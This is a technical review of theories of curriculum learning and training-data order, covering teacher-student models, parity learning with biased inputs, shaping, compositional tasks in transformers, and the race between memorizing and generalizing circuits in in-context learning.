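Curricula usually order examples by difficulty, which the mode equation does not describe. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) develops a theory around a task that Bengio and colleagues used in 2009. The teacher is a single-layer network that assigns inputs to two classes and ignores some of their components, half of them in most of the analysis. The student, also a single layer, must learn which components matter and how to weight them.

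An example's difficulty depends on the variance $\Delta$ of its irrelevant components. Easy examples have $\Delta = 0$, so only the relevant components carry signal. Hard examples have $\Delta = 1$, so the irrelevant components vary as much as the relevant ones. Saglietti and colleagues compared easy-first, hard-first and shuffled training.

Four numbers describe the student at any moment: the size of its weights on relevant inputs, $Q_r$, and on irrelevant inputs, $Q_i$, the size of the teacher's weights, $T$, and the overlap $R$ between the student's relevant weights and the teacher's. The student's accuracy on new examples is

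$$\mathcal{A}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{R}{\sqrt{T\,(Q_r+\Delta Q_i)}}\right).$$

For instance, if the student's relevant weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the teacher's and $Q_i$ is half as large as $Q_r$, accuracy is about 86% on easy examples and 76% on hard ones. The entire gap comes from the term $\Delta Q_i$, the noise from the student's weights on irrelevant inputs.

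Saglietti and colleagues derived update equations for $Q_r$, $Q_i$ and $R$ in *online* learning, where the student sees each example only once. Solving these equations is up to a million times faster than simulating the network, so they could tune the learning rate, the initial weights and the *weight decay* (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) separately for each order of the data.

Easy examples help because the update rule changes each weight in proportion to its own input. During the easy phase every irrelevant input is zero, so the irrelevant weights change only through weight decay, while the relevant weights learn from clean examples. When training moves to hard examples, the student already classifies many of them correctly. Its errors are smaller, so the updates add less noise to the irrelevant weights.

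Saglietti and colleagues found that, with every setting tuned, easy-first training beat shuffled training for every dataset size they examined, although the gains in final accuracy were modest. Hard-first training came last overall, but it beat shuffling under some conditions and was the best order when both the dataset and its share of easy examples were small. When the initial weights were large, hard-first training won, and easy-first training led only while the student was still on easy examples. Easy-first training did not help when the teacher used every input, because the student had no irrelevant inputs to learn to ignore. They concluded that in online learning a curriculum mainly speeds up training and does little for the final accuracy.

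Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, had already proved a related result for linear regression, where the loss is convex. They defined an example's difficulty as its loss under the best possible solution. In expectation, one training step brings the weights closer to that solution when the example is easier, because hard examples add a penalty proportional to the difficulty times the square of the learning rate. The gain is therefore in speed, and it shrinks as the learning rate falls. They also found that, among equally difficult examples, those with the highest loss under the current weights give the fastest progress, provided the learning rate is small enough.

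### Replaying the data, with and without an elastic penalty

Most networks outside large-scale language modeling see their training data many times. Saglietti and colleagues therefore considered a student that trains to convergence on the easy examples, then to convergence on the hard ones. The student's loss has a single minimum in each phase, so the second phase ends at a point that depends only on the hard examples, and the curriculum has no effect on the result. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Wu and colleagues found so little benefit from curricula in standard image classifiers.

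The curriculum regains its effect if the second phase keeps some memory of the first. Saglietti and colleagues added an elastic penalty to the second loss,

$$\frac{\gamma_{12}}{2}\,\lVert W_2-W_1\rVert^2,$$

where $W_1$ holds the weights at the end of the first phase, $W_2$ the weights being trained, and $\gamma_{12}$ sets the strength of the pull. They took the idea from methods that protect a network's old skills while it learns new ones.

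In the one-weight example from the first section, batch A has its lowest loss at 0 and batch B at 1. Training on A until convergence and then on B takes the weight to 1, regardless of A. With an elastic penalty of strength $\gamma_{12}=0.25$ pulling the weight towards the first phase's result, it settles at $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$ and stays there however long training on B continues. Reversing the order gives 0.2. The penalized loss still has a single minimum, but its position depends on the first phase's result.

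With the penalty, both staged orders beat shuffled training in test accuracy almost everywhere, and easy-first did better than hard-first. The gains were larger than in online learning. The order cannot explain all of the gain, since hard-first training also beat the baseline. Splitting the data gives the algorithm information about which examples are clean, which the shuffled baseline lacks. The staged runs also have an extra setting to tune, the strength of the penalty.

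The curriculum helped most when the teacher used few of the inputs and the share of easy examples roughly matched the share of inputs the teacher used. With far fewer easy examples, the first phase estimated the teacher's direction poorly, and the pull then kept the student near that estimate. With many more, the easy examples alone contained enough information to solve the task, and the shuffled baseline could use it just as well. When the teacher used more than half of the inputs, the curriculum could reduce accuracy.

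They also tested the prediction on images. Each input showed a photograph to classify next to a distracting one, whose contrast set the difficulty. A single-layer network trained with the elastic penalty classified hard images more accurately when it saw the easy ones first, particularly when easy images made up much of the dataset. This is encouraging, but this network is the same kind of learner as the theory's student, so the test does not show that the result carries over to deep networks.

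### Where order changes the odds

The student in Saglietti and colleagues' theory cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum because its loss has only one minimum. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the student can get stuck. The data form four clusters in a plane hidden among a very large number of noisy dimensions. Clusters on opposite sides of the center belong to the same class, so no straight line separates the classes. A two-layer network solves the task only if at least one hidden neuron lines up with each cluster. If two neurons settle on the same cluster and leave another uncovered, the network may never learn to cover it.

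Extra neurons make it less likely that a cluster is left uncovered. If each neuron were equally likely to settle on any of the four clusters, four neurons would cover all of them in about 9% of runs, and ten neurons in about 78%. This is a version of the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that large networks do well partly because some subset of their initial weights happens to be well placed.

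The curriculum started with the clusters three times as far from the center as normal, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise, and reduced the distance to normal during the first 10% of training. The comparison runs saw either the same easy examples scattered at random or no easy examples. With moderate noise, the curriculum left fewer clusters uncovered and ended with a lower loss. In a separate test, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues placed three of four neurons correctly and started the fourth at various angles. With the curriculum, the fourth neuron found the missing cluster from a wider range of angles.

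With longer training, the shuffled runs lost any advantage their easy examples had given them, but the curriculum kept its lead because its networks more often reached a solution that covered the clusters. Among these theories, this is the clearest example of a curriculum changing the odds of reaching a particular solution. With very little noise and long training, however, the curriculum did worse than ordinary training, because its strong early signal committed each neuron to the nearest cluster and suppressed the random movement that might have freed it.

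Making the network wider reduced the curriculum's advantage, since a wide network usually covers all four clusters without it. Widening also raised the noise level at which the curriculum helped most. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found a similar pattern with real images that they had made harder with noise or distracting frames. On clothing images, the curriculum's gain grew until the layers were 100 neurons wide and then shrank. Network width is therefore a second possible explanation for the weak results with ordinary image classifiers, but it doesn't explain why curricula sometimes help very large language models. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest that even these models may be small relative to the difficulty of their tasks, but leave the question open.

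### Several tasks and the best order for them

Some curricula teach the parts of a task before the whole. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) models this with a student that learns by trial and error. Each sub-task consists of $T$ yes-or-no choices, and the student updates its weights only if it gets all of them right. An untrained student rarely does, so the time to learn a sub-task grows roughly as $2^{T-2}$. The full task combines the sub-tasks in a weighted vote, and the student must also learn the vote's weights.

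For two sub-tasks, training directly on the full task multiplies that time by approximately

$$\frac{1}{(V_1^0V_1^*)^2+(V_2^0V_2^*)^2},$$

where $V^0$ is the weight that the student initially gives each sub-task and $V^*$ is the correct weight. If the student starts at (0.8, 0.6) and the correct weights are (0.6, 0.8), the factor is about 2, which is roughly the cost of learning the two sub-tasks separately. If it starts at (0.98, 0.2) and the correct weights are (0.1, 0.995), the factor is about 20, and separate practice saves a great deal of time, even after adding a shorter phase to learn the combination. Lee and colleagues also found that separate practice protected the student against noise in the updates to its voting weights. In one noisy example, the student with separate practice learned the whole task while the student trained directly on it failed.

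When a network learns tasks in sequence without review, their order also affects how much it forgets. Li and Hiratani calculated the average error over all tasks after training on the last one and derived two rules for reducing it. The least typical tasks should come first and the most typical last, and consecutive tasks should be dissimilar. For five tasks arranged in a chain, with each most similar to its neighbors, the order A-B-C-D-E was among the worst and A-E-C-D-B was among the best. The worst order had about seven times the error of the best. Both rules also raised average accuracy in small image classifiers.

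The model has no final phase where the network reviews all the tasks together. If such a phase determined a unique solution, as in the mode example, training for long enough in that phase would remove the differences between orders. Li and Hiratani's rules are therefore most useful when review is impossible or impractical. Li and Hiratani also found that an order can lead at first and fall behind around the fourth task, so choosing the best next task at every step may not give the best final result.

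Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, optimize the whole schedule at once. They start from the kind of summary equations that Saglietti and colleagues used and treat the order of difficulty, the learning rate or the choice of task as a control variable. Established methods from control theory then find the schedule with the lowest final error. This is feasible because the equations track a few summary numbers instead of every weight. The approach could settle which order is best within a given model, including when the learning rate changes at the same time, but a schedule that is optimal for a two-layer student may work poorly for a transformer.

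### What these models cannot represent

Two deep linear networks can differ in mechanism only in which input directions the output depends on or in how the computation is divided among the layers. The two-cue example produces the first kind of difference, and it resembles a language model that could rely on either of two features that always occur together in its training text. But a deep linear network cannot represent two different algorithms, such as the counting and matching rules for parentheses. The student that classifies clusters has distinct solutions, but the good and bad ones differ in accuracy, while the harder cases in transformers involve competing mechanisms that perform equally well in training.

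The mode equation also cannot describe an induction head that forms and later fades while training continues on the same data, because with fixed data and small steps the strength $a$ always moves towards $s$ and then stays there. None of these models has attention heads, so they cannot show whether a network reads an answer from the context or recalls it from its weights, or whether one circuit must form before another can. In Lee and colleagues' model, each sub-task has its own network by design. They speculate that a student without this separation might find an alternative solution if it trained directly on the full task, and that this solution might generalize less well to new combinations.

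Other theories cover two of the remaining questions: whether a network can learn a task in a feasible number of steps, and when it changes from memorizing to generalizing.

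## Theories in which order decides whether a task is learned

A deep linear network eventually learns every mode in its data, so staging the data mostly changes how long that takes. For some other tasks, of which *parity* is the standard example, training time without a curriculum grows so fast with problem size that training becomes infeasible.

Each input to the network is a list of $d$ numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label $f$ is the product of $k$ of them, so it is +1 if an even number of those $k$ are −1, and −1 otherwise. This rule is called a parity, and the network has to find out which $k$ numbers it uses. With $d=100$ and $k=20$, there are about $5\times10^{20}$ possible sets of $k$ numbers. Someone who knew that the rule was a parity could find the right set from roughly 100 examples by solving simultaneous equations, but gradient descent does not solve the problem that way.

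### Why balanced inputs give no signal

If every number is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the product of any one number $x_j$ and the label averages to zero over many examples. This holds for an irrelevant $x_j$ because it is independent of the label. It also holds for an $x_j$ in the hidden set, because the two copies of $x_j$ cancel (since $x_j^2=1$) and leave the product of the other $k-1$ numbers, which averages to zero.

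The product of the numbers in any wrong set is uncorrelated with the label, even if the set contains nineteen of the right twenty. Gradient descent improves a network by following such correlations, so it can't tell that a set with nineteen right numbers is closer than a set with none. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, point out that a learner with no such correlations to follow may have to search through all the sets. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent with limited precision needs $d^{\Omega(k)}$ computation, so the exponent grows with $k$.

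### The signal in biased inputs

Now let each number be +1 more often than −1, independently of the others, with mean $\mu$. The label then has mean $\mu^k$. For a number in the hidden set, $x_jf$ is still the product of the other $k-1$ numbers, and its mean is now $\mu^{k-1}$. For an irrelevant number, $x_jf$ has mean $\mu\cdot\mu^k$. Subtracting the product of the two separate means gives the covariance:

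$$\text{Cov}(x_j,f)=\begin{cases}\mu^{k-1}-\mu^{k+1}=\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2) & \text{if } x_j \text{ is in the hidden set}\\ \mu^{k+1}-\mu^{k+1}=0 & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

With $\mu=0.9$ and $k=10$, the covariance for a relevant number is $0.387\times0.19\approx0.07$. An estimate from 3,000 examples has a standard error below 0.01, so the ten relevant numbers stand out. The covariance is much smaller when the bias is too weak or too strong. At $\mu=0.5$ it is only 0.0015, because a product of nine such numbers averages close to zero. At $\mu=0.998$ it is 0.004, because the inputs hardly vary. It is largest at $\mu=\sqrt{(k-1)/(k+1)}$, which is 0.905 for $k=10$.

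The first gradient step can pick up this signal directly. If a hidden neuron's weights start at zero and the loss is lower when outputs rise and fall with the label, the gradient for weight $j$ is proportional to $\text{Cov}(x_j,f)$. The step enlarges the weights on the relevant inputs and leaves the others near zero.

However, Cornacchia and Mossel found that ordinary networks could fit biased examples perfectly and still make many errors on balanced ones. With 100 numbers and $\mu=0.9$, a typical biased example contains about five −1s, while a balanced one contains about 50. Cornacchia and Mossel's curriculum therefore trains the network first on biased inputs, which let it identify the hidden set, and then on balanced inputs, which let it learn the function everywhere.

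They prove that this works for a two-layer network under either of two losses. The table leaves out logarithms and the dependence on the desired accuracy.

| | Hinge loss (a standard loss for classification) | Covariance loss (devised for the proof) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | $d^2$ | $k$ |
| Batch size | $d^{10}$ | $d^2k^3$ |
| Training steps | $d^6$ | $k^4$ |
| Total computation | $d^{19}$ | $d^3k^8$ |

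In both cases $k$ no longer appears in the exponent, but the assumptions are restrictive. $k$ must be even, and for the hinge loss it can be at most half of $d$. The first layer trains on a single, very large biased batch and then stays fixed while the second layer trains on balanced inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel also choose the initial weights and learning rates to suit the proof. For $d=100$ the hinge-loss figure is $10^{38}$, far more than the number of possible sets at $k=20$. The theorem therefore describes how the required computation grows, but doesn't predict how much a real run would need.

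Their experiments used more ordinary training and did much better than that. A network with 100 hidden neurons learned a parity of 20 numbers out of 100 in 16,000 epochs. Its training started with a bias of $\mu=0.95$, almost exactly the best value in the formula above. Its error on balanced inputs stayed at 50% throughout the biased stage and fell quickly to zero after the switch. A network trained only on balanced inputs was still at chance after 25,000 epochs.

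### A function that defeats the same curriculum

Cornacchia and Mossel also describe functions that this kind of curriculum cannot teach. In a *Hamming mixture*, the label is the parity of one hidden set when the input contains few +1s and the parity of a different set when it contains many. Suppose the label switches sets when three eighths of the input's numbers are +1, and the biased stage uses inputs in which a quarter are +1. When $d$ is large, practically every biased example falls below the threshold, so the network learns about the first set only. Nearly all the balanced inputs that follow depend on the second set, so the earlier training does not help.

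The theorem covers any curriculum with a fixed number of stages that ends on balanced inputs. If the second set grows with $d$, each such curriculum has a threshold at which noisy gradient descent fails to beat guessing in a feasible number of steps. Since Cornacchia and Mossel choose the threshold after fixing the curriculum, a teacher who knew the threshold might succeed by adding a stage just beyond it. They conjecture that changing the bias gradually would also work.

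### Mixed inputs: the same data in both arms

The parity experiments confound order with content, because the networks in the balanced arm never received a biased example. Cornacchia and Mossel acknowledge that their method needs a source of labeled examples with any bias the teacher chooses, while practitioners usually have a fixed dataset.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, removed the confound. In their data, a small fraction $\rho$ of the inputs are sparse (mostly +1s) and the rest are balanced. Both arms train on this mixture, but the curriculum arm starts with the sparse inputs alone. These can be selected by counting −1s, whereas selecting the easy examples in Saglietti and colleagues' theory requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant.

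Random order makes the task harder to learn because it dilutes the signal. In the full mixture, the gap in covariance between relevant and irrelevant numbers is $\rho$ times its value in the sparse inputs. If 1% of the inputs are sparse, the gap is 100 times smaller. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the gap takes roughly 10,000 times as many examples as it would with sparse inputs alone. Separating out the sparse examples for the first stage requires only 100 times as many, because that stage leaves the other 99% of the data unused.

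Abbe and colleagues prove that for parities of six or more numbers, when the fraction $\rho$ of sparse examples is below about $d^{-4}$, the curriculum needs about $d$ steps and random order needs at least about $d^2$. This shows that order alone can matter, but the setting is extreme. With $d=100$, fewer than about one example in 100 million would be sparse. The $d^2$ bound applies only to a noisy version of gradient descent, because nobody has a method for proving such bounds for the ordinary version.

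A gap appeared in experiments under less extreme conditions. On a parity of five numbers out of 100, with fresh examples at every step, training with the curriculum took about the same number of steps whatever the share of sparse inputs, while training in random order took longer as the share fell. When half of the inputs were sparse, the curriculum did slightly worse than random order. Abbe and colleagues also tried sums of two parities. The curriculum helped with one sum, helped mostly with the shorter parity in another, and did almost nothing for a third.

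### Order as the only source of signal

The inputs can also stay balanced throughout training. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) generate them by a random walk, in which each example either repeats the previous one or differs from it in one randomly chosen number. Each example on its own is perfectly balanced. The parity changes only when the flipped number is in the hidden set, so recording which flips change the label would reveal the whole set in roughly $d\log k$ steps.

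Cornacchia and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can extract this information with a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, for any fixed $k$. The proof uses a loss that compares the change in the network's output between consecutive examples with the change in the label. The result extends from parities to any function of $k$ numbers, as long as each of them affects the output often enough. With large batches and a standard loss, the advantage disappears, because the average over a long stretch of the walk is close to the average over independent examples. In experiments with 50 numbers and one example per step, though, networks trained with a standard squared loss also learned a parity of five from the walk, while networks given the same number of independent examples learned almost nothing.

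Problems as hard to learn as parity may be rare in natural data. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) prove in *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* that a small random shift in the average input makes a broad class of hard functions about as easy to learn as a linear one, and extend the result to functions that depend on only a few ±1 inputs. Since real inputs are seldom exactly balanced, a network may often get some signal without any curriculum.

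### Easy and hard examples for a transformer

Language tasks often require chaining facts. Suppose a prompt states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks on which day John plays. The model has to supply from its weights the fact that quarterbacks play football. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study an abstract version of this task, in which the answer takes $k$ lookups in the prompt alternating with $k$ lookups in the weights. Each lookup maps one of $N$ items to another. A transformer can do this with about $\log_2 k$ layers because each layer can join two chains from the layer below, doubling their length.

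If every training example needs the full chain, learning is hard for the same reason as with parity, because a partly correct chain is uncorrelated with the final answer. Wang and colleagues prove this for *statistical query* learners, which receive only approximate averages over the data. This model captures much of what gradient descent does. These learners need $N^{\Omega(k)}$ queries or examples, although about $Nk$ examples contain enough information.

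Two training methods reduce the requirement to roughly $k^4N^6$ examples for each chain length. The first is a curriculum that starts with chains of one pair of lookups, then moves to two, four and so on, with each stage training one more layer. The second trains on all these lengths together in random order. The mixture works because a layer that has not yet learned its step attends evenly to every position. The layer above then gets no useful signal and its gradient is zero, so the layers learn one after another even though the examples are not ordered by length.

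The proofs rely on simplifications, such as a network made only of attention layers with some of the weights fixed in advance. In a test with standard transformers, one trained on 100,000 examples of lengths one, two and four learned the longest chains, while one trained only on length four did not. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a one-layer transformer trained with rewards similarly did better on the longest chains when its training data also included short ones.

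For these tasks, having easy examples matters more than putting them first. Order mattered in Abbe and colleagues' parity data because easy examples were very rare, whereas Wang and colleagues' mixture gives every length equal weight in the loss. This may also help explain why *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage for either curricula or random sampling at a fixed budget when fine-tuning several families of language models on synthetic reasoning problems. Random sampling already supplies easy problems, and pretrained models may have learned the simple steps. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) notes in its review of the theory that the proven gains from curricula in pretraining depend on tailored data, specialized architectures or unusual training procedures.

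### Shaping: learning the parts before the whole

Animal trainers teach a complex task by rewarding its components first, a method called *shaping*. In Lee and colleagues' model from the previous section, a student learns sub-tasks and how to weight them, but only from episodes in which it gets all $T$ choices right.

Three numbers, called *order parameters*, describe the student's progress on a sub-task. With $W$ for the student's weights, $W^*$ for the teacher's and $N$ for the number of inputs, they are

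$$Q=\frac{W\cdot W}{N},\qquad S=\frac{W^*\cdot W^*}{N},\qquad R=\frac{W\cdot W^*}{N}.$$

$Q$ and $S$ measure the size of the two sets of weights and $R$ measures their alignment. The student gets a single choice wrong with probability $\epsilon=\tfrac1\pi\cos^{-1}(R/\sqrt{QS})$. If $Q=S=1$, this probability is 1/2 at $R=0$ and 1/3 at $R=0.5$.

Early in training, $R$ grows at a rate proportional to $(1-\epsilon)^{T-1}$. With $T=8$, this factor is 1/128 for an untrained student and about 1/17 once $R$ reaches 0.5. Learning therefore speeds up as $R$ grows, and most of the training time is spent while $R$ is small, which accounts for the $2^{T-2}$ growth given earlier.

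Practicing $K$ sub-tasks separately and then combining them takes a total time of about

$$K\,2^{T-2}+P_0^{\,2-T},$$

where $P_0$ is the chance of getting one choice right in the full task just after practice. The table applies the formulas to two sub-tasks when the student's initial voting weights are (0.97, 0.26) and the correct ones are (0.26, 0.97). It treats the practiced sub-tasks as perfect, which makes $P_0$ equal to 2/3, and leaves out constants and learning rates.

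| Choices per episode | Direct training | Separate practice | Learning to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 512 | 128 | 11 |
| 12 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 58 |

Separate practice is about three to four times faster here. For these voting weights the advantage cannot exceed a factor of four, because each extra choice doubles the time for both direct training and practice. This advantage is much smaller than in the parity result, where the curriculum removed $k$ from the exponent. In direct training, learning one sub-task also makes complete successes more common, which speeds up learning the others.

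Without noise, shaping affects how fast the network learns in this model. It protects against noisy updates to the voting weights because the network has already learned the sub-tasks when that noise begins.

### Between a speed effect and a mechanism effect

In theory, the parity curriculum also affects only the speed of learning. A network trained on balanced inputs would presumably find the hidden set eventually, and further training would then remove the difference between the two networks. For a parity of 20 numbers out of 100, however, a search that tried a billion sets per second would take up to 17,000 years. This makes it impossible to apply the control recommended earlier, training every run for several times as long as the slowest successful one. In any run of feasible length, only the network trained with the curriculum computes the parity, while the other performs at chance.

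Whether order decides if a task is learned, or only how quickly, depends on the size of the problem. A parity of five numbers out of 100 has only 75 million possible sets, and Abbe and colleagues' networks learned it from a million balanced examples. At that size, a network trained without the curriculum can catch up, so the curriculum affects only speed. Even when catching up is impossible, the two networks do not end up with different mechanisms for the task, as two networks with different rules for parentheses do, because one of them has not learned it.

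When the training set is fixed, order can affect whether a network generalizes. In another experiment with five-number parities, Abbe and colleagues trained two groups of networks on the same sets of 10,000 to one million examples. The curriculum group fit the sparse examples first and then the whole set, while the other group trained on the whole set throughout. Both continued until their training loss was close to zero. At some dataset sizes, only the curriculum networks were nearly perfect on new examples. The others fit the training data without generalizing, presumably by storing individual examples. This result is closer to showing that order changes the mechanism a network learns, although Abbe and colleagues did not examine the networks' internal computations or test whether much longer training would have closed the gap.

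## Memorizing or generalizing: what task diversity and its timing decide

Abbe and colleagues' networks could fit a fixed set of parity examples without learning the rule behind them. Similarly, transformers trained for in-context learning can memorize their training tasks without learning to solve new ones, and they are more likely to do so when the training data contain few tasks.

In the basic experiment, a researcher draws $K$ tasks at random and keeps them fixed throughout training. The number $K$ is called the *task diversity*. Each training sequence includes examples that reveal the answer, so the network can lower its loss either by storing the $K$ tasks in its weights or by learning to work out the answer from the examples. Testing it on new tasks shows which it did. Networks fail this test when $K$ is small and pass it when $K$ is large, and the switch happens over a narrow range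 of $K$.

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) uses a very simple setup. Each task pairs a random vector of 63 numbers (the item) with a label of +1 or −1, and $K$ is the number of distinct pairs used in training. A training sequence shows 100 labeled items, then repeats one of them without its label, and the network must supply the label. The network has one attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. When $K$ was well below 10,000, the network could label familiar items that were missing from the context but failed on new items. When $K$ was well above 10,000, it could label new items shown in the context but failed on familiar items missing from it.

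Lack of room to store more tasks is not what makes Nguyen and Reddy's network generalize. They tested this by training its feed-forward part alone on between 500 and 50,000 pairs. Even with 50,000, five times the threshold for generalizing, its error fell fast enough that it was on course to memorize them all.

### A race between two subcircuits

Nguyen and Reddy's explanation relies on speed. They assume that the network contains two separate subcircuits whose outputs add up. The feed-forward part recalls the last item's label from the weights, while the attention head finds the matching item in the context and copies its label. Two numbers describe the head: $\beta$ measures how sharply its attention focuses on the match, and $w$ how strongly the label found there affects the answer. While both are small, gradient descent gives

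$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,(e^{\beta}-c_2w),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of labeled items in the context, and $c_1$ is the average probability that the feed-forward part gives to the wrong label. The factor $c_2$, between 0 and 1, also depends only on the feed-forward part. The race goes as follows:

1. At the start, the feed-forward part is guessing, so $c_1$ is 1/2. The head learns slowly because its attention is spread over $N$ items.
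2. As the feed-forward part memorizes labels, $c_1$ falls. Both equations contain $c_1$, so the head learns even more slowly. The head has almost no effect on the speed of memorizing at this stage.
3. If $c_1$ gets close to zero before the head has formed, too little error remains to train the head, and the network stays a memorizer.
4. If the head forms first, the loss drops abruptly, and it is memorizing that slows down for lack of error.

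The sum of $2c_1$ over time predicts whether the head forms. This sum grows at the same rate as time at first, then more slowly as the network memorizes. The head forms when the sum reaches approximately $N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$, where $\beta_0$ is the initial value of $\beta$. If the sum stops growing before then, the head never forms.

By training feed-forward networks separately, Nguyen and Reddy found that the clock's final reading grows as $K^{0.7}$. This is their *memorization scaling law*. Doubling the number of pairs therefore gives the head about 1.6 times as long to form. Setting the final reading equal to the head's requirement gives the threshold:

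$$K^*\propto N^{1/0.7}\,e^{-\beta_0/0.7}.$$

The threshold should thus grow as the context length to the power 1.43. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the full transformer. This is good evidence for the race, since the 0.7 exponent used in the prediction came from networks with no attention head.

The formula also explains why runs on the same data can end differently. Raising $\beta_0$ by only 0.1 lowers the threshold by about 13%, so near the threshold the random initial weights determine which subcircuit wins. In about 250 runs near the threshold, most networks either learned to use the context fairly early or had not done so when training stopped at about 450,000 steps. Few learned to late in training, because the clock advances mostly early and a head that has not formed by the time it slows is unlikely to form at all. Near the threshold, changing the number of tasks therefore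 changes the probability that a network learns to use the context.

If a few items are common and most are rare, the network may never finish memorizing the rare ones, which gives the head enough time to form. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that such skewed data favor in-context learning. The balance of labels within each sequence also matters. Normally, the correct label is slightly more likely to be the more common one in the context, because the matching item's own label is included in the count. This weak signal pushes $w$ in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy put exactly 50 labels of each kind in every context, the signal disappeared, the threshold rose sharply, and many more runs failed to learn from the context.

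### Four strategies and two thresholds

Gibson and colleagues gave a two-layer transformer more complicated tasks. Each sequence came from one of $K$ fixed Markov chains over ten symbols, and the network had to predict the next symbol. They identified four strategies:

| | Uses how often each symbol occurs | Uses pairs of neighboring symbols |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalizing** | Predicts each symbol in proportion to its frequency so far | Looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol |
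| **Memorizing** | Recognizes the chain by its frequencies and recalls its transition probabilities | Recognizes the chain by its pairs and recalls its transition probabilities |

The memorizing strategies also use the context, but only to identify which stored chain produced it. They predict well from a shorter sequence, but they fail on chains that were not in the training data.

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by ablating the connections between parts of the network one at a time. The generalizing strategy that uses pairs relies on an induction head. In the memorizing strategy that uses pairs, the second attention layer averages information about all the pairs in the sequence, and the feed-forward layer after it turns this average into a prediction. The average identifies the chain: when they replaced the average from a chain A sequence with one from a chain B sequence, the network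 predicted according to chain B. The two strategies are different mechanisms by the standard set out earlier.

Every network started by predicting from symbol frequencies. What it did next depended on $K$:

- **Fewer than about 94 chains:** the network memorized the chains and never formed an induction head.
- **Between about 94 and 7,000:** it formed an induction head and generalized, but with more training on the same data it went over to memorizing. This is *transient generalization*.
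- **More than about 7,000:** it formed an induction head and, as far as they could tell, would have kept it indefinitely.

The lower threshold comes from a race between memorizing and forming the induction head, like the race in Nguyen and Reddy's work. Above the threshold, the time the induction head takes to form does not depend on $K$, while memorizing takes longer as $K$ grows. At 94 chains, some of the 64 seeds formed the head early, and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

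The upper threshold is less certain because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it. They measured how long networks kept generalizing before their training loss fell below what generalizing alone could achieve. This time rose steeply with $K$, and the fitted curve goes to infinity near 7,000. A separate estimate, from the share of chains that networks memorized, gave about 5,000. Both estimates are based on four seeds.

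Capacity seems to set this upper limit. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the average into a prediction lowered the limit tenfold, while enlarging the part that encodes the pairs barely changed it. The same circuit could also generalize without an induction head when the average could hold enough numbers and the data contained enough chains. Good performance on new chains therefore does not prove that a network uses an induction head.

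### Slowing one circuit, speeding up the other

To test whether the lower threshold depends on how fast the circuits form, Gibson and colleagues changed each circuit's speed separately. In one intervention, they scaled the gradient for the first attention layer's attention to the previous symbol, which the induction circuit needs. This didn't change how the network computed its answers, but the induction circuit formed more slowly, and the threshold rose from about 94 chains to about 190.

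In the other, they fed the chain's true identity into the second feed-forward layer. This sped up memorizing, because the network no longer had to work out which chain it was seeing. The threshold rose about tenfold, to roughly 900, though they added no new chains to the training data.

Both interventions favored memorizing. The table shows what the shifted thresholds imply for four values of $K$.

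| Chains | Ordinary training | Induction circuit slowed | Chain identity supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | memorizes | memorizes | memorizes |
| 150 | generalizes first | memorizes | memorizes |
| 500 | generalizes first | generalizes first | memorizes |
| 2,000 | generalizes first | generalizes first | generalizes first |

Slowing the induction circuit is the cleaner test, because supplying the chain's identity also gives the network information it normally lacks. Both shifts are consistent with a race between the circuits, although they rest on four seeds. In all four rows $K$ is below 7,000, so a network that generalizes first should eventually memorize as well. In these experiments, the circuits' relative speed determines whether the network goes through a generalizing stage, and the number of chains determines whether it ends up memorizing or generalizing.

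Changes to the data can also slow the formation of the induction circuit. In these chains, the next symbol is slightly more likely than chance to repeat the one just before the current symbol. According to Gibson and colleagues' theory, this small bias starts the network attending to previous symbols. When they removed the bias in a much simplified transformer by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence, attention to the previous symbol grew more slowly at first, with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

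### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same behavior without referring to circuits. They borrow from cognitive science the idea of *rational analysis*, which explains behavior as the best response to the data given limited computing resources. They treat a network's predictions as a weighted average of two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that every sequence comes from one of the $K$ training tasks, and the generalizing predictor assumes that it could come from any task of the same kind. After $t$ training steps, the log-odds in favor of the memorizing predictor are

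$$\eta=\gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K)-\Delta C(K).$$

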